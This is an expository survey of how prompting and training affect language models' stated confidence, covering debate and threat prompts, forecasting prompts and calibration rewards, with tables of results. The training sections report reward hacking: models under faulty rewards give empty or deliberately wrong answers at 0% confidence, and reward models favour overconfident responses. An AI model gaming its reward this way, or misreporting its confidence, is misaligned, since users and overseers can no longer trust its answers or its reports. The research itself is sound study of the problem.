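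When models debated copies of themselves, their confidence that they would win rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the researchers told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence started at 50.0% but still rose to 57.1%. The opponents' arguments should have lowered at least some of these confidence levels.

This resembles the explanation effect in people, since someone else chose the position each model had to defend. However, the models rated their confidence in winning a debate, not in the truth of a claim. Prasad and Nguyen couldn't establish who had won because their AI judges contradicted each other and sometimes themselves, but they did show that the two sides' confidence ratings couldn't both be right.

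Confidence rose less when the prompt told each model to think about why it would win but also to "explicitly consider why your opponent could win". It went from 67.0% to 70.1%, a rise of 3.1 points. The final figure was still 20 points too high on average, so the extra instruction mostly stopped the models from becoming more confident but did not correct their initial overconfidence.

### Threats and objections without reasons

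Some prompts push the model's confidence down without giving it anything new to think about. Ding and colleagues tried two on the vision-language models. One warned that the model would be "punished if the answer is not right but you say certain". The other, sent in a second turn, began "I don't think your answer is right".

The threat worked as intended on Qwen2.5, a text-only model that answered written versions of the Dyn-VQA questions:

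| Prompt | Right answers called certain | Wrong answers called certain | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 40% | 14% | 0.63 |
| Threat of punishment | 9% | 3% | 0.53 |

Confident mistakes fell from 9.9% of all answers to 1.8%. But the model also stopped calling most of its right answers certain, and the AUROC calculated from these shares fell nearly to chance. A user who wanted to know which answers to check would have been better off without the threat. The small Qwen2.5-VL, the version that takes images, became more overconfident instead. Ding and colleagues found that the 72-billion-parameter version became less overconfident, so the small one may not have followed the instruction.

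LLaVA's response to the objection shows most clearly that a model can become less confident without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. When told that its answer was probably wrong, it took back every answer. On MMMU Pro, its alignment was 0.678 after the objection and 0.322 after a threat in the second turn. These figures add up to exactly 1, as they would if the model called every answer uncertain in one case and every answer certain in the other. Alignment was about twice as high after the objection, but neither set of judgements distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Ding and colleagues set the objection results aside for this reason.

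An objection repeated after every answer isn't evidence about any of them, so it shouldn't change a model's answer or its confidence. Models tend to treat it as evidence anyway. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compared a model's changes in confidence with those of an ideal reasoner and found that contrary advice had about twice the influence it should have.

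Pressure can still be informative if the researcher looks at which answers stay the same under it. Xiong and colleagues added misleading hints such as "I think the answer might be ..." to questions for GPT-3.5, and measured confidence by agreement across five such runs. AUROC averaged 0.70, better than the 0.56 for confidence stated after a single chain of thought. Agreement across five runs without hints did slightly better, at 0.73.

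### A record of past mistakes

Fang and colleagues gave models real information about their overconfidence instead of a warning. A model first answered 50 questions about common misconceptions, each with four options, and stated its confidence in every answer. For confidence $c$, it scored

$$30\log_2(4c) \ \text{ if right}, \qquad 30\log_2\!\bigl(\tfrac{4}{3}(1-c)\bigr) \ \text{ if wrong}.$$

An answer given with 90% confidence earned 55 points if right and lost 87 if wrong, while one given with 99% confidence earned 60 or lost 187. Under this scoring, a model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. The researchers then showed the model its whole record before each new question, including the scores and a running verdict such as "OVERCONFIDENT", and asked it to think step by step.

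Compared with step-by-step reasoning alone, the record lowered ECE in all four models, from an average of 0.166 to 0.130. AUROC fell in three of the four, and the average dropped from 0.692 to 0.677. The record apparently lowered the models' stated confidence overall without improving how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

Fang and colleagues say the method needs no labelled data for calibration, but the 50 practice questions need known answers. A user could also use those answers to fit a simple rescaling formula, which would preserve the order of the answers and wouldn't lengthen every later prompt.

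### Forecasts

Questions about the future are a useful test because a model can't have memorised the outcome. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) used 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. One was whether the company X would declare bankruptcy that year. They put each question to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two versions of Claude 3.5, using a plain request for a probability and 37 variations on it.

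The table shows how some of these prompts changed the Brier score, where a negative number is an improvement, and how far the forecasts were from 50% on average:

| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | – | 13.4 points |
| In how many of 100 similar cases would it happen? | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 | 15.9 |
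| Step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 | 15.2 |
| Simulate a debate | −0.003 | 13.9 |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | +0.033 | 17.5 |
| Reason by Bayes' rule | +0.030 | 19.9 |

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and the models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. The last two prompts made scores significantly worse and removed most of that advantage. None of the improvements was significant in the main analysis after the researchers corrected for testing so many prompts. In a simpler analysis, the improvements from both prompts about past frequencies remained significant, but the improvement from the pros-and-cons prompt did not.

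The prompt asking for a list of pros and cons is the closest equivalent to the two-by-two table from 1980. The 95% interval for its effect is roughly −0.020 to 0.002, which is consistent with no effect or a modest benefit, but not with an improvement large enough to make the prompt a reliable remedy. The warning about overconfidence changed neither the score nor the forecasts.

A second study with the same questions added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and tested longer prompts. One had the model give past frequencies, pros and cons, and explanations written as if the event had happened and as if it had not. This changed the Brier score by −0.009, again not significantly. A prompt that had the model reflect on "yes" and "no" in several steps changed it by +0.004. A prompt written by expert human forecasters, which had the model work through the odds under different conditions, made forecasts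 significantly worse (+0.023).

Brier scores alone can't show whether any of these prompts traded discrimination for calibration. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures the two separately for much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, predicting the results of scientific studies. Their forecasts distinguished likely from unlikely results better than chance but scored worse overall than always answering 50%, because the probabilities were systematically too low. Telling the models to start from 50%, the true base rate, helped somewhat. In general, prompting improved calibration modestly but made discrimination worse. A warning about overconfidence would have been the wrong advice, since the models were already underconfident.

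According to *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), writing a rationale before "Yes" or "No" often pushes the probabilities of those two words towards 0 or 1, which is another case of answer conditioning. After any request for reasons, a forecaster should therefore use the model's stated probability or the average over several runs, rather than the probabilities of those words.

### Supporting against contradicting reasons

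In 1980, Koriat and colleagues had one group of people write only a supporting reason and another group write only a contradicting one. No published experiment seems to have done the same with models, though several come close. Ding and colleagues asked for an explanation but not for objections, and when they told the model "I don't think your answer is right", they gave no reason. The forecasting prompts ask for both sides together. Yoon and colleagues cut a reasoning trace down to its supporting steps, which made stated confidence too high, but the edit also removed hedging words. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, a case for one side raised confidence and a case for both raised it less, which fits the human results, but nobody knew the right answer.

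A proper test would fix the model's answer and then ask it for one of four things, chosen at random: a supporting reason, a contradicting reason, one of each, or unrelated text of the same length. Giving a contradicting reason would probably lower the model's confidence, but the important question is whether it would lower confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones.

### The prompts compared

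| Prompt | Likely effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the chosen answer | Little change | Weak: mostly small vision-language models |
| Think step by step | Lower ECE in ordinary models, mainly through better answers; little change in reasoning models | Strong for ECE, mixed for discrimination |
| Rate each step and multiply | Lower numbers, especially after long working | Weak |
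| Rate the answer as someone else's | Less overconfidence; unclear effect on discrimination | Moderate: six models in the best test |
| List several guesses with probabilities | Lower ECE on hard questions in 2023 models; unreliable in newer ones | Strong for the old result, moderate for the decline |
| Rate invented rivals separately | Lower ECE, and better discrimination where token probabilities are available | Moderate: one study, but several models |
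| Argue one assigned side | Higher confidence in that side | Moderate: debates with no reliable winner |
| Argue several sides, then weigh them | Lower ECE, often a worse Brier score | Weak: one model, with tools as a confounder |
| Threaten or contradict the model | Unpredictable shifts; discrimination can vanish | Moderate: small models |
| Show a scored record of past answers | Lower ECE; slightly worse discrimination | Moderate: one study, four models |
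| List pros and cons of a forecast | Little or no improvement | Moderate: 100 questions |
| Start a forecast from past frequencies | Slight improvement at most | Weak: significant in only one of two analyses |

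## Can training make a reasoning model report its uncertainty accurately?

Many prompts lower a model's confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Developers can instead change what they reward during training. Most reasoning models are trained on questions with known answers, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p$ whether the model states 10% confidence or 100%, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to report doubt. Replying "I don't know" also earns 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward.

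This reward is neutral about stated confidence. It explains why training might leave overconfidence uncorrected, but not why training would make it worse.

### Reward models that prefer high confidence

Another common kind of training does favour confidence. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which one they prefer, then train the chatbot to score highly with it. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on two copies of the same response that differed only in a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when people had rejected the response itself.

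The effect on a chatbot depends on whether it states its confidence during training. These are results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, when it answered without reasoning first:

| Version of the model | Share correct | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.718 | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Ordinary preference training | 0.764 | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| Some training prompts ask for confidence | 0.775 | 0.222 | 0.511 |
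| The same prompts, with a corrected reward model | 0.771 | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| The same prompts, with adjusted rewards | 0.770 | 0.046 | 0.584 |

For this model, ECE fell after ordinary preference training in nine of twelve comparisons (six question sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning), often because accuracy rose, although Leng and colleagues write that such training harms calibration. The harm is clearer when the training prompts asked for confidence, which allowed the reward model's bias to affect training. ECE was then higher than before preference training in nine of the twelve comparisons.

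To correct the reward model, the researchers trained it to prefer high confidence on responses people had liked and low confidence on those they had rejected. Their other method raises the reward for high confidence when a response scores above the recent average and lowers it when the score is below. Both methods reduced ECE on CommonsenseQA, but neither raised AUROC above its original level.

### A reward for honest confidence

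Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, keep the reward for right answers but subtract the squared gap between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome $z$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong):

$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one costs 0.81. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

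As with the Brier score, reporting $q = p$ maximizes the expected reward, which is then $p^2$. Because $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 30% chance. Reporting these probabilities earns an average of 0.36 for A and 0.09 for B, while reporting 90% confidence in A earns 0.27.

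The reward for right answers is essential because, with the squared gap alone, an honest report on A would receive an average penalty of 0.24, while a nonsense answer with 0% confidence would receive none. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which earned it a perfect ECE and Brier score but zero accuracy.

The size of the penalty matters too. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that a right answer must never earn less than a wrong one given with the same confidence. Doubling the squared gap breaks this rule. A right answer with 10% confidence would then earn −0.62, compared with −0.02 for a wrong one. The best expected reward becomes

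$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1),$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. On such questions, the model does better by being wrong on purpose and reporting 0%.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, using a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed at random. HotpotQA questions require facts from two different paragraphs. The last row replaces the squared gap with a logarithmic score, which adds $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the model's stated confidence. With this score, the model earns more reward by answering wrong on purpose when its chance of being right is below about 65%.

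| Reward | Easy questions correct | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 |
| Minus the squared gap | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 |
| Minus twice the squared gap | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 |
| With a logarithmic score | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 |

Models trained with the faulty rewards sometimes replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A user might welcome that reply to a hopeless question, but doubling the penalty also eliminated almost half of the model's right answers to the medium questions.

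A faulty reward doesn't always cause this behaviour. Both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of hard mathematics problems, but doubling the penalty made almost no difference on an easier set. Damani and colleagues tried the logarithmic score on HotpotQA with a larger model and saw no collapse.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

In their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions or 15,000 mathematics problems. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer from two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. With the new reward, the model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what might be wrong and then states its confidence. Each cell below gives the share correct, ECE and AUROC.

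| Training questions | Reward | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (before training) | 0.397 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.533 / 0.40 / 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Right answers only | 0.630 / 0.37 / 0.50 | 0.539 / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Minus the squared gap | 0.621 / 0.03 / 0.69 | 0.562 / 0.21 / 0.68 |
| Mathematics | None (before training) | 0.561 / 0.39 / 0.56 | 0.478 / 0.45 / 0.53 |
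| Mathematics | Right answers only | 0.729 / 0.26 / 0.47 | 0.525 / 0.49 / 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Minus the squared gap | 0.727 / 0.10 / 0.67 | 0.509 / 0.25 / 0.60 |

Rewarding only right answers lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar questions, but only because accuracy rose. The models' accuracy and ECE add up to almost 100% on every kind of question, which suggests that they were almost always fully confident. Their confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Such training doesn't always have this result, since Zeng and colleagues found that Skywork-32B was better calibrated than the distilled model it started from.

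The new reward improved discrimination as well as calibration, so the model did more than lower its confidence uniformly. Accuracy on familiar questions fell by less than one percentage point. On unfamiliar questions, ECE was about half as high as with the ordinary reward, but still 0.21 or more. The derivation shows which confidence report gets the highest reward on the training questions, but it doesn't guarantee what the model will report on others.

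The model's confidence in rival answers suggests the same problem. When the model answered the same question several times, its confidence in the different answers added up to close to 100% on HotpotQA, as it should, but to more than 100% on unfamiliar questions.

A developer could instead leave the first model unchanged and train a second one to predict whether the first model's answers are right. Damani and colleagues tried this with another 7-billion-parameter model. It did nearly as well on HotpotQA (ECE 0.07, AUROC 0.66), but its discrimination was much worse on unfamiliar questions (AUROC 0.58). This approach also requires running two large models.

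The loss of accuracy can be larger. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) used the same reward to train three models on mathematics problems. Compared with rewarding only right answers, it lowered accuracy on familiar mathematics questions by 0.6 points in Qwen3-8B, 2.0 in Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 in a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On unfamiliar questions, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE was 0.20, down from 0.50, but its AUROC was only 0.54, so most of the improvement in ECE must have come from lowering confidence in general.

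### The reward or the reasons?

The written analysis may have improved confidence independently of the reward. Damani and colleagues tested this by running the HotpotQA models with and without it. The table gives ECE on familiar and then unfamiliar questions:

| Reward during training | Without analysis | With analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.34 / 0.39 |
| Minus the squared gap | 0.09 / 0.26 | 0.03 / 0.21 |

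The reward made far more difference than the analysis. The analysis helped, but it more than doubled the response length, from 113 tokens to 249. Its benefit may also be overstated for the model with the new reward, because that model always wrote an analysis during training and went without one only in this test.

The researchers tested whether the analyses contained useful information by training other models to predict whether a response was correct, with its stated confidence removed. Small models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters predicted better when the response included an analysis, while a 7-billion-parameter model did about as well without one. The analysis therefore seems to spell out doubts that a more capable model could infer from the solution alone.

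### Different targets before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues have the model state its confidence twice, before it reasons and after it answers. CALIBER trains the first report to match the share of 32 attempts at the question that succeed, and the second to match whether this particular answer is right. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of successful attempts, the reward for the two reports is

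$$\bigl[1 - (q_{\text{before}} - \hat{p})^2\bigr] + \bigl[1 - (q_{\text{after}} - z)^2\bigr],$$

with additional points for a right answer and for following the format.

The first report comes before any particular attempt, so it can only reflect how often the model solves the question. Training this report on individual outcomes would favour the same number on average, but the training signal would be noisier. Training the second report on the shared success rate would be a mistake, because this would penalise the model for lowering its confidence in a failed attempt, even if it had detected an error.

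Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on mathematics and also tested them on other subjects. Each cell gives the ECE and AUROC of confidence after reasoning. The middle column shows results with the reward from Damani and colleagues.

| Model | Questions | Right answers only | Minus the squared gap | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Mathematics | 0.211 / 0.502 | 0.092 / 0.753 | 0.028 / 0.806 |
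| 7B | GPQA | 0.609 / 0.503 | 0.149 / 0.601 | 0.093 / 0.585 |
| 7B | TriviaQA | 0.317 / 0.674 | 0.161 / 0.814 | 0.082 / 0.809 |
| 7B | SimpleQA | 0.789 / 0.627 | 0.546 / 0.655 | 0.296 / 0.669 |
| 30B | Mathematics | 0.162 / 0.528 | 0.029 / 0.807 | 0.022 / 0.797 |
| 30B | GPQA | 0.400 / 0.503 | 0.130 / 0.618 | 0.025 / 0.731 |
| 30B | TriviaQA | 0.418 / 0.509 | 0.144 / 0.808 | 0.111 / 0.857 |
| 30B | SimpleQA | 0.942 / 0.506 | 0.437 / 0.670 | 0.399 / 0.673 |

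CALIBER had the lowest ECE of the three in every row, though its advantage in discrimination was less consistent. Its accuracy on mathematics was lower than with the ordinary reward, by 0.9 points for the smaller model and 1.6 points for the larger one. The mathematics scores may be slightly too high for all the methods, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which version of each model to report.

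Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets to check whether the choice of targets matters. On unfamiliar questions, the swapped version had a higher ECE in all six comparisons. On mathematics, its ECE was higher for the larger model (0.087 against 0.022) but not for the smaller one (0.024 against 0.028). The larger model's result may be partly due to the training schedule, since the swapped version is described as having 100 steps of training on both reports, whereas CALIBER had 400.

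A simpler method, which trained only the second report and used the shared success rate as the target, did better than expected. On mathematics, the smaller model's AUROC was 0.793 with this target, compared with 0.753 when the target was the individual outcome. AUROC over a mixture of questions depends mostly on knowing which questions are hard, and the model learns this from training on the shared rate.

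The two reports also show what reasoning contributes. The table gives average confidence before and after reasoning in CALIBER models:

| Model | Questions | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Mathematics | 0.785 → 0.835 | 0.626 → 0.545 |
| 7B | TriviaQA | 0.641 → 0.813 | 0.514 → 0.540 |
| 7B | SimpleQA | 0.429 → 0.468 | 0.372 → 0.339 |
| 30B | Mathematics | 0.936 → 0.868 | 0.912 → 0.646 |
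| 30B | TriviaQA | 0.899 → 0.797 | 0.885 → 0.525 |
| 30B | SimpleQA | 0.878 → 0.534 | 0.876 → 0.443 |

In every row, reasoning widened the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. But the larger model's first confidence report was almost useless. On SimpleQA, it reported about 88% confidence before reasoning and got 5% of the questions right. Training had not taught it to recognise questions it couldn't answer, and it was still far too confident after reasoning.

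### Confidence stuck at a few values

Two papers from September 2026 offer an explanation for why the right reward may not be enough. A model learns only from the numbers it happens to try. Wang and colleagues show that the pressure to use a number more often is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating number $i$, $u_i$ is its expected reward, $J$ is the average reward over all the numbers, and $\eta_i$ is the model's raw score for that number. If a model says "60%" once in a thousand responses, the pressure towards 60% is multiplied by 0.001, however much better that report would be.

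Before training, the three models examined stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of responses. After one of them, Qwen3-8B, was trained with the reward from Damani and colleagues, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples with varied confidence before reinforcement learning. They collect 50 answers to each question and set each answer's confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a question 70% of the time, the target is 85% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones. They include equal numbers of examples at each confidence level, and train the model to imitate the reasoning only from right answers. This step improved calibration and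 discrimination across five reinforcement-learning methods, while accuracy stayed similar.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proposes not having the model write a number at all. Its method, CREDO, reserves two special tokens, $H$ and $L$, and takes their relative probability as the confidence:

$$q = \frac{P(H)}{P(H) + P(L)}.$$

If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, confidence is 75%. This value can vary smoothly, and training can adjust it directly, without the model first having to generate a better number. CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration in the paper's tests on mathematics and code. But users would see its confidence only if the developer displayed it.

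Training can lead a model to use the full range of confidence levels, as Qwen2.5-7B did in the HotpotQA experiment by Damani and colleagues. It started as a base model, so it may have had fewer fixed tendencies for training to change.

### Questions without a checkable answer

All these rewards depend on knowing whether an answer is right. Damani and colleagues used only mathematics problems with numerical answers because mistakes by the automatic checker can make training unstable. Such mistakes also change the confidence a model learns to report. If a checker rejected one in ten right answers, a model that was always right would learn to state 90% confidence, because that is how often its answers would be marked right.

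An essay or advice on a personal dilemma may have no agreed answer to check it against. The corrected reward model from Leng and colleagues could still be used, since it relies on people's preferences. But confidence would then reflect how likely people are to prefer the response, which may have little to do with whether it is true.

Some questions don't give enough information to answer them. Tan and colleagues ask whether a model should reply "not enough information" with 100% confidence or guess with almost no confidence. Either could be an honest report, and the reward is higher for whichever response the answer key counts as correct.

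### Reasons that match the number

None of these rewards depends on whether the written reasons support the stated confidence. A model could list several serious doubts, state 95%, and earn the full reward for confidence as long as 95% was its true success rate. In the mathematics experiment by Damani and colleagues, the analyses were mostly generic and seldom referred to particular steps of the solution, yet confidence became much better calibrated.

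One attempt to make the analyses more specific was to train the model first on 500 examples written by DeepSeek-R1. This raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model would often find the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

Lee and Lee have the model state its confidence in its reasoning, $q_r$, separately from its confidence in the answer, $q_a$. They penalize the model by a multiple of $(q_a - q_r)^2$ when the answer is right and of $q_r^2$ when it is wrong. On unfamiliar questions, the method reduced Qwen2.5-7B's ECE from 0.20 to 0.16 but left AUROC at 0.54. In the Llama model, it recovered more than half of the accuracy lost on mathematics.

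But the training never checks the reasoning, so a flawed argument that reaches the right answer earns the same reward as a sound one. Lee and Lee used another language model to judge the reasoning afterwards and found that confidence in the reasoning was better calibrated, though they acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes.

A model's reported confidence can also change for reasons that don't appear in its written reasoning. Zhao and colleagues lowered it by altering a few of the model's internal components. To test whether a trained model bases its confidence on the doubts it writes down, researchers could replace a serious doubt with a trivial one, keep the solution and answer the same, and see whether the confidence changes.
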